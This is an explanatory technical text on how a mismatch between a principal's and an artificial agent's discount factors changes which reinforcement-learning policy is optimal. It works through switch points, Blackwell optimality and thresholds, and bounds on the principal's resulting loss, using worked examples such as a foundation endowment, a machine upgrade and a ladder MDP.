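# When a principal and an artificial agent discount the future differently

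## Discount factors, horizons and agents that act for someone else

The head of a charitable foundation hands its endowment to an artificial agent. She measures success by the money the foundation pays out in grants, and the agent has the same objective except for its discount factor. For every year of waiting, she multiplies a grant's weight by 0.90, while the agent multiplies it by 0.97. Suppose the fund can pay out $1 million today, or invest the money and pay out $2 million in ten years. To her, the later grant is worth 0.90^10 × 2 = $0.70 million today, so she would pay now. To the agent, it is worth 0.97^10 × 2 = $1.47 million, so the agent waits. If the money can double again over the following ten years, the agent waits again for the same reason. If the two discount factors were swapped, the agent would fail her in the opposite way, by spending the money at once when she wanted to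 wait.

Economists and computer scientists call this weighting discounting. Both fields mostly use a model that Paul Samuelson introduced in 1937, in which the value of a future is a weighted sum of the value of each moment. The foundation's head is the *principal*, the person or body the agent acts for and whose preferences are used to judge the result. Her yearly multiplier is her *discount factor*, γP, and the agent's is γA. A *discount mismatch* occurs when the two factors differ but the reward function is the same. An agent is *impatient* if γA is below γP and *patient* if it is above. At the extreme, a *myopic* agent has γA at or very near zero and gives little or no weight to anything beyond the immediate reward.

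### States, actions and value

The standard model for such problems is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability of moving from each state to each other state under each action, and a reward for each action in each state. For the foundation, the state is the size of the endowment, the action is how much to pay out this year, the transition probabilities describe the investment returns, and the reward is the money paid out. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Its *value* is the expected sum of its rewards, each weighted by its delay:

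V(π, γ) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here π is the policy, R is the reward function, and s and a are the state and action at each step. The reward at step t is multiplied by γ^t. An optimal policy is one with the highest value.

Because γ is part of the formula, a policy can be called optimal only once γ is fixed. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that if one runs the same algorithm with two discount factors, it is unclear which of the two resulting policies is better. When the agent acts for a principal, the better policy is the one with the higher value at γP. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) make the same distinction in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, where the evaluation discount factor is a fixed part of the problem and the guidance discount factor is a setting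 of the planning algorithm.

### Why 0.99 and 0.995 are far apart

The patience set by γ can also be expressed as a *discount rate*, ρ = −ln γ, which is higher when the agent is less patient. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), is the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … and is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. The *half-life* of a reward's weight, the delay at which it falls to one half, is ln 2/ρ.

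| γ | Discount rate ρ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Weight of a reward 200 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 10 | 6.6 | below 0.000001 |
| 0.99 | 0.0101 | 100 | 69 | 0.13 |
| 0.995 | 0.0050 | 200 | 138 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.82 |

Raising the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the horizon from 100 steps to 200. The same increase from 0.9 lengthens it only from 10 steps to about 10.5. The horizon is 1/(1 − γ), so a small change in γ has a large effect when γ is close to 1. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. With γ = 0.99, rewards more than 100 steps away hold 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the total weight.

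A small change in the discount factor γ can greatly change how much weight an agent gives to distant rewards. While training OpenAI Five, a team of neural networks that learned the video game Dota 2, OpenAI (2018) raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during one run. This lengthened the half-life of a future reward from 46 seconds of play to five minutes.

An agent's horizon in seconds depends on how long each step lasts. A γ of 0.99 per day leaves a reward one year away with only 0.99^365, or 2.6%, of its weight, while a γ of 0.99 per year leaves it with 99%. Engineering details can therefore change an agent's patience even when γ stays the same. Castro mentions that agents playing Atari games usually repeat each action for four frames, though the earliest work used five. At γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 actions in both cases, which is 400 frames when each action lasts four frames and 500 when it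 lasts five.

### What a discount factor can stand for

The foundation's head discounts because she would rather see grants made sooner. This discounting as preference is part of what she wants. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, list economic reasons for it, including inflation and interest, as well as human short-sightedness.

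A discount factor can also represent a constant chance that the process ends. Suppose that in each period the process ends with probability 1−γ, whatever the agent does. The probability that it survives t steps and the reward at step t arrives is then γ^t. The expected undiscounted sum of rewards until the process ends therefore equals the discounted value, and a decision maker with no preference for sooner rewards acts as if she had one. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, express this with a hazard rate λ, the risk of ending per unit of time. The probability of survival to time t is e^(−λt), so γ = e^(−λ), and the hazard rate equals the discount rate ρ. The equivalence holds only if the risk does not depend on what the agent does. Dewanto and Gallagher give someone switching off a robot as an example of such an outside ending,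 and they warn that a constant γ may be inaccurate where the ending depends on states or actions.

In much of machine learning, though, γ has neither meaning, and developers include it because the algorithms work better with it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the two classical reasons. First, with bounded rewards and γ below 1, an endless sum of discounted rewards stays finite. Second, the Bellman operator becomes a contraction. This operator re-estimates each state's value from the next reward plus γ times the value of the state that follows, and each pass shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its former size. Cutting an error to a hundredth can take about 460 passes at γ = 0.99 and about 920 at 0.995. Dewanto and Gallagher add a statistical reason. A learner has to estimate long sums of rewards from noisy samples, and a lower γ reduces the noise but introduces bias.

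When γ should change depends on what it represents. If the foundation's legal position becomes more secure, a γ that represents the risk of closure should rise, but one that represents the head's preference should stay the same. A γ chosen to suit the algorithm should change when the developer gets more data or a better algorithm, even if the foundation's circumstances stay the same.

When preference and risk both apply, their factors multiply. A principal who weights each year's delay by 0.98 and sees a 3% yearly chance of closure has γP = 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.951, a horizon of about 20 years. If a developer sets the agent's γ to 0.951 and also builds the 3% risk into the simulated world it plans in, the agent counts the risk twice. Its overall factor is then 0.922 and its horizon about 13 years.

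### How a mismatch arises

The mismatch most often arises when a developer lowers the agent's discount factor to make training work. Suppose the principal's horizon is 200 days, so that γP = 0.995 per day. The developer trains the agent at 0.995 and learning is erratic, so he lowers the discount factor to 0.99 and learning becomes stable. The agent's best policy is now the best policy for someone with half the principal's horizon, and an audit of the reward function would not reveal the mismatch.

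Several papers report that high discount factors make agents harder to train. In *Reward Tweaking* (2020), a standard control algorithm failed on a simulated task once γ went above 0.99, and the paper suggests that practical algorithms have a maximum workable discount factor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), which trained agents to adjust the settings of another algorithm, found that larger discount factors made long-range planning easier but learning less stable. The effect was starker in *Enrichment-Oriented Virtual Screening of Perovskite Solar Cells through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where three learning algorithms stayed near the level of random choice at γ = 0.99 and all improved substantially at γ = 0. The paper suggests, as a possible mechanism, that a high γ weakens the part of the learning signal that depends on the action. Whatever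 the cause, a developer with those results would ship the myopic agent. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that the discount factor should ideally come from the task, but that people lower it for stability even when the objective has no discounting.

Scarce data is another reason to plan with a lower discount factor. When an agent estimates its model from few observations, a long horizon makes its plans depend more on the model's errors. Jiang and colleagues point out that at γ = 0 the best policy is to take the action with the highest immediate reward in each state, so errors in predicting the next state cannot affect it. As γ rises, more policies could turn out to be optimal, which gives the planner more ways to overfit. In experiments on 1,000 small random MDPs, they evaluated policies at a discount factor of 0.99 and found that planning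 with a lower guidance factor could produce policies that scored better. The best guidance factor rose with the amount of data. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) later proved in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* that, for several learning methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding an explicit penalty of the sort statisticians use against overfitting.

So an impatient setting can serve a patient principal while the agent's model is poor. When the model is accurate, according to Jiang and colleagues, a lower γ leads to worse decisions and its only benefit is to save computing time. However, a setting chosen when data were scarce can easily remain in use after more data become available.

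Some developers lower γ on purpose to make agents finish faster. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) trained language models with a reward for correct answers that shrinks with every token of reasoning. The models reasoned more briefly and stayed as accurate as models trained without discounting. To preserve accuracy, though, γ has to be close enough to 1. Take a simplified choice of the kind they analyse. A short attempt takes one step and succeeds 80% of the time, so it is worth 0.8γ. A longer attempt always succeeds but takes two or three steps with equal probability, so it is worth 0.5γ² + 0.5γ³. At γ = 0.9 the values are 0.72 and 0.77, and the agent chooses the longer attempt. At γ = 0.8 they are 0.64 and 0.58, and the agent chooses the short one, which is wrong one time in five, even if its principal wanted brevity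 only among correct answers.

The problem is easy to miss in benchmarks because researchers have built a mismatch into the scoring. Castro notes that agents playing Atari games maximise discounted reward in training, while researchers report the undiscounted total, which is equivalent to evaluating with a discount factor of 1. He asks researchers to state both discount factors. Doing so would be even more useful outside benchmarks, where the evaluation factor is a person's own discount factor.

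These practices produce impatient agents, but others produce patient ones. Lefebvre and Durand (2024) observe in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* that people working in simulated environments tend to adopt the large discount factors of the Atari literature, whereas applied projects with little data often use extremely low ones. A discount factor of 0.99 taken from that literature may be far too high for a principal who needs results within ten steps. Better performance at longer horizons also tempts developers to raise the discount factor. OpenAI's later account of the same system, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), reports that continuing to train a skilled agent with a longer horizon raised its win rate, with diminishing returns, up to the longest horizons tested, 6 to 12 minutes. More foresight improves play because a game has a fixed end and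 an agreed winner, but a foundation's head who wants grants made this decade has no such reason to want a more patient agent.

In what follows γA means the discount factor that the agent really maximises with, which need not be the number in the training script.

### Principals who discount hyperbolically

The formula for value assumes that the principal's weights fall by the same proportion at every step, but people's weights often don't. *Hyperbolic discounting* gives a reward at delay t the weight 1/(1+kt), where a larger k means less patience. This weight drops steeply at first and then more and more slowly.

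Hyperbolic discounting can reverse a person's preference. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) cites the finding that many people would take $20 now over $50 in three weeks, but would choose the $50 if both payments were moved three years into the future. If k is 1 per week, a payment t weeks away is divided by 1 + t. Today the $20 is worth 20 and the $50 is worth 50/4 = 12.5. Seen from three years (156 weeks) away, they are worth 20/157 = 0.13 and 50/160 = 0.31. The person therefore plans to wait for the larger sum, but changes her mind when the smaller one is less than a week away. A constant weekly discount factor γ prevents this reversal, because the ratio of the two values is 50γ³/20 at any distance. Lattimore and Hutter prove that if a decision maker applies the same weights, counted from the present, at every moment, only a constant factor guarantees that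 she will stick to her plans.

Such reversals need not be foolish. Fedus and colleagues, following the biologist Peter Sozou, show that if a reward has a constant but unknown hazard rate (its risk of being lost), and the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the probability that the reward survives to time t is exactly 1/(1+kt). A reward that has survived for a year is probably safe, so waiting one more day adds little risk. Researchers disagree somewhat about how well this hyperbolic curve describes people. The review *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* describes an experiment in which people chose healthy snacks more often a week ahead than on the spot, but also cites later studies that challenge the hyperbolic account of such switches.

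An agent with a constant γA cannot match a hyperbolic principal's discounting at every delay. With k = 1 per week, her weight on a reward falls by half over the first week and by only about 2% over the week that begins a year from now. An agent with γA = 0.9 per week is more patient than she is for the first eight weeks of delay and less patient after that. The chapters ahead mostly give the principal a constant γP, so that the error always has the same direction.

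Even then, a developer can seldom determine γP to the third decimal place, and the table above shows how much that decimal matters. The agent will therefore be either too patient or not patient enough, and the question is which error does the principal less harm.

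## How the discount factor decides which policy is optimal

A gap between γA and γP harms the principal only if it changes what the agent does. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step. The agent can leave it running or stop it for a ten-step upgrade. The machine earns nothing during the upgrade and 1.1 per step forever after. Leaving it running is worth 1/(1−γ). Upgrading is worth 1.1γ^10/(1−γ), because the higher earnings start ten steps later. Upgrading is therefore better when 1.1γ^10 > 1, which means γ must be above 1.1^(−1/10), or about 0.9905.

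A discount factor at which the optimal policy changes, like this one, is a *switch point*. At γ = 0.99, leaving the machine alone is worth 100 and upgrading it is worth 99.5, so the agent leaves it alone. At γ = 0.995, the values are 200 and 209.2, so the agent upgrades it. A developer who lowers the discount factor from 0.995 to 0.99 to stabilize training, as in the last chapter, unknowingly stops the agent from upgrading the machine.

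In another problem, the same two discount factors can lead both agents to choose the same policy. If the upgrade takes five steps, the switch point is about 0.981 and both agents upgrade. If it takes twenty, the switch point is about 0.9952 and neither does. The switch comes at a discount rate of ρ = ln(1.1)/d, where d is the length of the upgrade, so doubling d halves the highest discount rate at which the upgrade is still worthwhile.

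### Why there are finitely many switch points

The machine has one switch point. Some problems have more, but any MDP with a finite number of states and actions has finitely many switch points. In such an MDP, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal, so with n states and m actions there are at most m^n policies to compare.

Take one of these policies. Let v be the list of its values, one for each starting state, r the list of its immediate rewards, and P the table of its transition probabilities. Each state's value is its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state:

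v = r + γPv, or (I − γP)v = r

Here I is the identity matrix. This is a system of n linear equations in n unknowns, and Cramer's rule expresses each unknown as one determinant divided by another. Both determinants are polynomials in γ, so the value of any policy in any state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023, *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*).

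The difference between two policies' values is also a ratio of polynomials, and it is zero only where its numerator is zero. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere has finitely many roots, so in any given state, two policies tie either at every discount factor or at only finitely many. Since there are finitely many policies and states, there are only finitely many discount factors at which policies that don't always tie do so. The ranking of the policies cannot change between one of these discount factors and the next.

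*Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Feinberg and He, 2026) states the current form of the result. The range of discount factors from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many intervals, and the set of optimal policies stays the same throughout each one. The optimal value changes continuously with the discount factor. At the boundary between two intervals, the old and new policies have the same value, so if γA and γP lie just on either side of it, the agent follows a different policy from the one the principal would choose, but the principal loses little.

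Some problems have no switch points. Feinberg and He prove that at a switch point, the optimal value cannot be the same in every state. If every state has the same value, it does not matter where an action leads, so the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward, whatever γ is. A mismatch between the principal's and the agent's discount factors can therefore matter only where the current action affects the value of the next state.

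### Neighbouring policies differ in one state

Suppose the machine can have a second upgrade after the first, which takes ten more idle steps and raises its earnings from 1.1 to 1.2. The second upgrade is worthwhile when (1.2/1.1)γ^10 exceeds 1, which means γ is above about 0.9913. An agent with γ below 0.9905 makes neither upgrade, one with γ between 0.9905 and 0.9913 makes only the first, and one with γ above 0.9913 makes both. At each switch point, the agent's choice changes in exactly one state.

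Smallwood proved in 1966 that this holds in every finite MDP, and *What is your discount factor?*, by Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, restates and builds on the result. If the second upgrade raised earnings to 1.21 instead of 1.2, both choices would change at once, at 0.9905. Smallwood's theorem covers this case by allowing an interval of zero length, on which the agent makes only the first upgrade. Such an in-between policy always exists because the old and new actions are equally good in each state at the switch point, so any combination of them is also optimal.

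The result makes switch points much easier to find. Two policies that differ in one state can change rank only where the difference in immediate reward, plus γ times the difference in the expected value of the next state, equals zero. To find the range of discount factors over which a policy stays optimal, one need only compare it with the policies that differ from it in one state. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 80 of these, out of about 95 trillion policies.

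A developer who knows the principal's discount factor, γP, can check whether an agent's policy is optimal for the principal. *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that a policy is optimal at a given discount factor if no change to its action in a single state would improve it. So the developer can value the agent's policy at γP and try the alternative actions in each state, one at a time. If none of them improves the policy, the mismatch in discount factors does no harm in this problem.

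### A closer discount factor can be worse

It would be natural to expect that moving γA towards γP always helps, or at least does not hurt. This is false. Consider a plan that pays 1 now, costs 5 at the next step and pays 6 at the step after that. Its value is

1 − 5γ + 6γ² = (1 − 2γ)(1 − 3γ)

The plan's discounted value is positive when γ is below 1/3, negative between 1/3 and 1/2, and positive again above 1/2. A very impatient agent accepts the plan for the first payment because it gives little weight to the later cost. A moderately patient agent refuses because it gives the cost more weight but still gives too little to the final payment. A more patient agent accepts because it gives the final payment enough weight for the two payments together to outweigh the cost.

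The same thing happens at realistic discount factors if the payments are further apart. With 100 steps between payments, γ^100 replaces γ in the formula, and agents refuse the plan when γ is between about 0.9891 and 0.9931.

| Discount factor | Value of the plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.44 | accept |
| 0.99 | −0.03 | refuse |
| 0.995 | 0.17 | accept |
| 0.999 | 1.39 | accept |

If the principal's discount factor is 0.995, an agent with a discount factor of 0.98 makes the choice she wants. If a developer raises the agent's discount factor to 0.99 to bring it closer to hers, the agent makes the wrong choice.

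Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the optimal policy can alternate between the same two policies any number of times as the discount factor γ changes. For any even number of chosen discount factors, one can build an MDP in which the switches happen at exactly those values. In their construction, one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. The other leads through a chain of states, and its value is a polynomial in γ whose coefficients are the rewards along the chain. Since a polynomial of high enough degree can pass through any given set of points, the rewards can be chosen so that the second action's value is exactly 1 at each chosen discount factor. With four switch points, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the chain needs five rewards.

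But repeated switching requires gains and losses to alternate. Suppose that one option, compared with another, brings only losses up to some step k and only gains afterwards. Dividing the difference in value by γ^k does not change its sign, and in the divided difference, the losses before step k count for less and the gains after it count for more as γ rises. The difference can therefore change from negative to positive only once. The upgrade has this form, as do most simple investments, but not plans that also have a large cost at the end, such as cleaning up a mine after it closes.

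### What "more patient" guarantees

Calling the agent with the higher discount factor the patient one therefore implies less than it seems to. *Comparative Patience* (Whitmeyer, 2024) proposes that Alice is more patient than Bob if, for any stream of payments, postponing some of them without changing the total never reduces the stream's value by a larger proportion for her than for him.

If being more patient means losing a smaller share of value to a delay, whoever has the higher discount factor is more patient when there are two periods, but may not be when there are three. Suppose Alice's discount factor is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.2, and each expects a payment of 1 now and another of 1 in the next period. Alice values this stream at 1.6 and Bob at 1.2. If the second payment is delayed by one period, the stream is worth 1.36 to Alice and 1.04 to Bob, so she loses 15% of its value and he loses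 13%. Bob loses a smaller share because the second payment made up less of the stream's value to him.

Whitmeyer's general condition explains the example. When both people give the first period a weight of 1, Alice is more patient only if Bob's weights fall by at least as much as hers at every step. Here Alice's weights are 1, 0.6 and 0.36, and Bob's are 1, 0.2 and 0.04. Bob's weight falls by more at the first step (0.8 against 0.4) but by less at the second (0.16 against 0.24). If the number of periods is finite, Alice is still more patient once her discount factor is close enough to 1. Over an endless horizon, no two different constant discount factors satisfy the condition, because the weights under the lower factor eventually get so close to zero that they fall by less than the weights under the higher one. With factors of 0.99 and 0.995, this happens after about 138 steps.

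If Alice has a higher discount factor than Bob, she will wait for a larger prize instead of taking a smaller one sooner whenever he would, a weaker guarantee that Whitmeyer attributes to Quah and Strulovici. It applies to a foundation choosing between one grant now and one larger grant later, but not to a plan with payments and costs at several dates. Knowing that an agent is more patient than its principal is therefore not enough to predict which of the principal's decisions it will get wrong.

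### Policies that stay optimal as γ approaches 1

There are finitely many switch points, so there is a largest one. The same policies are optimal for every γ between that point and 1. A policy that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1 is called *Blackwell-optimal*, after the statistician David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has one.

The proof, which Grand-Clément and Petrik outline, takes only a few more steps:

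1. For each pair of policies and each state, find the largest γ below 1 at which the two policies are worth the same. Skip the pairs that tie at every γ.
2. Let g be the largest number on this list. The list is finite and every number on it is below 1, so g is below 1 too.
3. Choose any discount factor above g and a policy that is optimal there. In every state, this policy is at least as good as each rival.
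4. As γ rises towards 1, a rival could overtake it only after drawing level with it, since values change continuously. But no such tie occurs above g. The policy therefore stays optimal all the way up.

The argument needs a finite list of candidate policies, and it can fail in more complex models. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, note that counterexamples exist when there are infinitely many states, unless one adds assumptions about how the process moves between them. If a fund can grow without limit, there may be no optimal policy. They also show that the classical theorem does not carry over directly to a decision maker who cares about risk as well as expected reward. Her best discounted policy usually changes from one step to the next, so there are infinitely many candidates, and only a modified version of the theorem holds.

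In a *robust MDP*, the planner knows only a set of possible transition probabilities and judges each policy by the worst of them. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) gives an example in which the worst-case values of two actions cross infinitely often as γ approaches 1, so no policy is Blackwell-optimal. The paper cites earlier work showing that a Blackwell-optimal policy exists if the probabilities for each state and action vary separately and the set of possibilities has finitely many corners.

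### Blackwell optimality and average reward

An agent can also do without a discount factor by maximising its average reward per step over an endless future. Every Blackwell-optimal policy does this, but a policy can have the best average without being Blackwell-optimal, because the average ignores anything that happens in a finite time. Suppose the machine can be upgraded in either 10 steps or 1,000, and both upgrades raise its earnings to 1.1 per step for ever. Both have an average of 1.1, so an agent that maximises the average has no reason to avoid the slow upgrade. A Blackwell-optimal agent always chooses the fast one, because the slow one gives up 990 steps of earnings at 1.1, or 1,089 in all.

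*Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2026) describes the average as "often too asymptotic" for this reason. A series of criteria lies between the average and Blackwell optimality. The first, *bias optimality*, compares the policies with the best average by what they gain or lose on the way to it. Further criteria break the remaining ties, and a policy that passes all of them is Blackwell-optimal.

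Maximizing average reward can also conflict with what a discounting principal wants. The upgrade would have the better average even if it took a million steps, but a discounting agent would find it worthwhile only if its effective horizon were longer than about ten million steps.

### The Blackwell threshold

The *Blackwell threshold* is the smallest discount factor above which every optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik define it under the name "Blackwell discount factor". For the machine with one upgrade, the threshold is 0.9905.

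The definition requires every optimal policy to be Blackwell-optimal because an agent with several optimal policies might choose one that isn't. In an example from the paper, an agent chooses between three actions. The first is worth 1, the second 6γ − 8γ², and the third (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The first action is optimal for every γ from 1/2 upwards and is the only Blackwell-optimal choice. At γ = 3/4, however, the third action is also worth exactly 1. If an agent with that discount factor chose the third action, a principal with a discount factor of 0.9 would get 0.96 instead of 1. Because of this tie, the threshold is 3/4 rather than 1/2.

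If the principal's discount factor γP and the agent's γA are both above the threshold, the principal loses nothing from the mismatch. Any optimal policy the agent finds is Blackwell-optimal, so it is also optimal at γP. In the machine example, agents at 0.992 and 0.9999 serve a principal at 0.995 equally well, although the agents' horizons are 125 and 10,000 steps.

### How close to 1 the threshold can be

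For the machine, a horizon of about 105 steps is long enough to make upgrading optimal. The smaller the gain from upgrading, the higher the threshold. If the upgrade raised earnings only from 1 to 1.001, the threshold would be about 0.9999 and the horizon about 10,000 steps. A bound on how close the threshold can be to 1 must therefore depend on how finely the rewards and probabilities can vary, as well as on the number of states. Allamigeon and colleagues consider MDPs with n states, whole-number rewards between −W and W, and transition probabilities that are multiples of 1/M.

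The horizon needed can grow exponentially with the number of states. Earlier constructions had shown that 1/(1−threshold) can be of order 2^(n/3), and a later one goes further. In its simplest form, the later construction resembles a ladder with n rungs. At the bottom, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or try to climb for a reward of −1. Each move up succeeds with probability 1/2, and any failure sends the agent back to the bottom. At the top, it receives a reward of 1 per step for ever.

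To reach the top, the agent needs n − 1 successes in a row, so on average it pays the fee 2^(n−1) times. An attempt is worth its fee when the discounted value of the prize, times the chance of winning it, is at least 1:

(γ/2)^(n−1) × 1/(1−γ) ≥ 1

At the threshold the two sides are equal, so the horizon 1/(1−γ) equals (2/γ)^(n−1), which is slightly more than 2^(n−1). With 11 rungs, an agent needs a horizon of about 1,034 steps, so one with γ = 0.999, whose horizon is 1,000 steps, stays at the bottom forever. With 21 rungs, it needs a horizon of more than a million steps. In general, the construction gives a horizon of more than (2W−1)M^(n−1).

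Allamigeon and colleagues also prove an upper limit. For every MDP of this kind,

1/(1−threshold) ≤ 1 + 4W M^(n−1) × C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋)

where the last factor is a binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 items (rounded down). For 11 states, W = 1 and M = 2, the limit is about 3.8 million steps. The general bound that Grand-Clément and Petrik gave in 2023 yields a number with more than 300 digits for the same case, so the improvement is enormous. Still, the worst 11-state problem could need a horizon anywhere between about a thousand steps and a few million, and closing this gap is an open problem.

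The ladder relies on actions with random outcomes. If every action has only one possible outcome and W stays fixed, the needed horizon grows more slowly, at most like exp(c√n log n) for some constant c. Allamigeon and colleagues construct cases in which it exceeds exp(c(n log n)^(1/3)), with a different constant c, so it can still grow faster than any power of n.

These are worst cases, and a particular problem may have a low threshold, as the machine does. But they show that we can't set γA to about 0.999 and assume that it is above the threshold. Setting it much higher is often impractical. Allamigeon and colleagues note that for some methods that learn without knowing the model, the work grows with the cube of 1/(1−γ). For the 21-rung ladder, that cube is more than 10^18.

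### When the principal is below the threshold

The guarantee requires both parties to be above the threshold, and a principal may well be below it. Suppose the principal has γP = 0.99 and the agent looking after the machine has γA = 0.999. The agent makes the upgrade, although the principal would prefer to leave the machine running. Raising γA further changes nothing, because every agent above the threshold upgrades. For the agent to act as the principal prefers, the developer has to lower γA below 0.9905.

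The ladder shows how badly a Blackwell-optimal policy can suit such a principal. With 11 rungs, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9999 keeps paying the fee until it reaches the top. For a principal with a factor of 0.995, whose horizon is 200 steps, this policy is worth about −75, while staying at the bottom is worth 0. Most of the rewards that would repay the fees arrive too late to matter to her, even though she is not short-sighted by ordinary standards.

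Below the threshold, even knowing whether the agent is more or less patient than the principal may not be enough to predict what will go wrong. Take again the plan with rewards of 1, −5 and 6 at intervals of 100 steps, and let γP be 0.99. The principal wants to refuse it. A less patient agent, at 0.98, makes the mistake of accepting it for the first reward, and a more patient agent, at 0.995, makes the same mistake for the last.

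## How much a mismatch costs the principal

The principal's *loss* is the value of her best policy minus the value of the agent's policy, both calculated at her discount factor, γP. When her discount factor is 0.995 and the agent's is 0.99, the agent leaves the machine running instead of making the ten-step upgrade. Upgrading is worth 209.2 to her and leaving the machine alone is worth 200, so she loses 9.2. On the ladder, a principal at 0.995 lost about 75 with an agent at 0.9999. For any problem, the two discount factors and the largest possible reward are enough to calculate an upper bound on this loss.

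### A ceiling on the loss

Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and a maximum, Rmax, and let HP and HA be the effective horizons of the principal and the agent. A policy that earned Rmax at every step would be worth Rmax × HP to the principal, and no policy can be worth more. For an impatient agent, the ceiling follows in four steps:

1. Raising the discount factor from γA to γP gives every later reward more weight, so no policy loses value. None gains more than Rmax(HP − HA), which is what a policy earning Rmax at every step would gain.
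2. The principal's best policy is therefore worth at most Rmax(HP − HA) more at γP than at γA.
3. At γA, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as hers, because the agent chose the best policy by that measure.
4. By step 1, the agent's policy is worth at least as much at γP as at γA.

Her policy can therefore beat the agent's by at most Rmax(HP − HA). For a patient agent, a similar argument gives Rmax(HA − HP). In terms of the discount factors, both results are

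loss ≤ Rmax × |γA − γP| / ((1 − γA)(1 − γP))

Petrik and Scherrer proved the version for an impatient agent in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor* (2008), and Jiang and colleagues later gave a shorter proof.

The most the principal could ever get is Rmax × HP. Dividing the ceiling on her loss by this amount gives a limit on the share she can lose, which is 1 − HA/HP for an agent less patient than she is and HA/HP − 1 for a more patient one. If the agent's horizon is half hers, she can lose at most 50%. If it is twice hers, the limit is 100%, which is uninformative because she could never lose more than that.

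The ceiling is usually much too high. In the machine example Rmax is 1.1 and the horizons differ by 100 steps, so the ceiling is 110, twelve times the real loss. Petrik and Scherrer call their inequality tight as a bound on the gap between the optimal values at two discount factors. That gap is largest when every policy earns Rmax at every step, but the principal then loses nothing because the agent's choice makes no difference. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same inequality and describes it as "usually very loose in practice".

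### The exact worst case

The true maximum loss is lower, and simple algebra gives it. Any policy produces a stream of expected rewards, each between 0 and Rmax, so we only need to compare the stream the principal wants with the one the agent takes. The agent's stream must be at least as good as the principal's when both are discounted at γA. The worst case is the pair of streams that gives the principal the largest loss under this condition.

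When the agent is more impatient than the principal, she gives later rewards more weight than it does, and the ratio of their weights grows with delay. She therefore loses most when the reward stream the agent chooses has all its advantages over the one she prefers early and all its disadvantages late. The agent's stream then pays Rmax at every step before step T and nothing afterwards, while hers pays nothing before T and Rmax at every step from T onward. Discounted at γA, the agent's stream is worth 1 − γA^T of the maximum and hers is worth γA^T. The agent is just willing to choose its stream when both are worth one half, so T is the half-life of a reward's weight for the agent.

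The principal then loses γP^T − (1 − γP^T), or 2γP^T − 1, of the most she could get. Let r = ρP/ρA. The period T contains r of her own half-lives, so γP^T = 2^(−r) and

share lost = 2^(1−r) − 1, for r below 1 (an impatient agent)

For a patient agent, the two streams change places. It waits for the late rewards when she wants the early ones, and

share lost = 1 − 2^(1−r), for r above 1 (a patient agent)

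When both discount factors are close to 1, r approximately equals HA/HP, so r = 0.5 means the agent is half as patient as its principal.

| Agent's patience relative to the principal's (r) | General ceiling | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 41% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 7.2% |
| 1.1 | 10% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | no limit | 99.8% |

The formulas are exact when the agent's half-life is a whole number of steps and very nearly right otherwise. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 has a half-life of about 69 steps. Suppose it can have either 1 per step for the first 69 steps or 1 per step from then on. It values the first stream at 50.02 and the second at 49.98, so it takes the first. A principal with a discount factor of 0.995 values the streams at 58.5 and 141.5, so she loses 83, or 41.5% of her maximum possible value of 200.

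When the mismatch is small, the principal loses roughly 0.7% for each 1% difference in discount rates, whether the agent is too patient or too impatient. When the mismatch is large, she can lose more if the agent is too patient. She can lose practically everything with an agent that is ten times too patient, but at most 87% of the maximum with one that is ten times too impatient.

These losses are shares of the most reward that any problem could offer. The loss can be a larger share of the reward available in the principal's own problem. If an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 can have a reward of 0.01 now or 1 in 459 steps, it takes the 0.01. A principal with a discount factor of 0.995 values the later reward at 0.10, so she loses 90% of what was available. Her absolute loss is 0.09, where the most any problem could offer her is 200.

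### Opposite behaviour, similar value

Suppose the principal's discount factor is 0.991 and the agent's is 0.990. The switch point for the upgrade is 0.9905, so the principal would upgrade the machine and the agent never will. Upgrading is worth 111.7 to her and not upgrading is worth 111.1, so she loses only 0.5% even though they disagree about the only decision in the problem.

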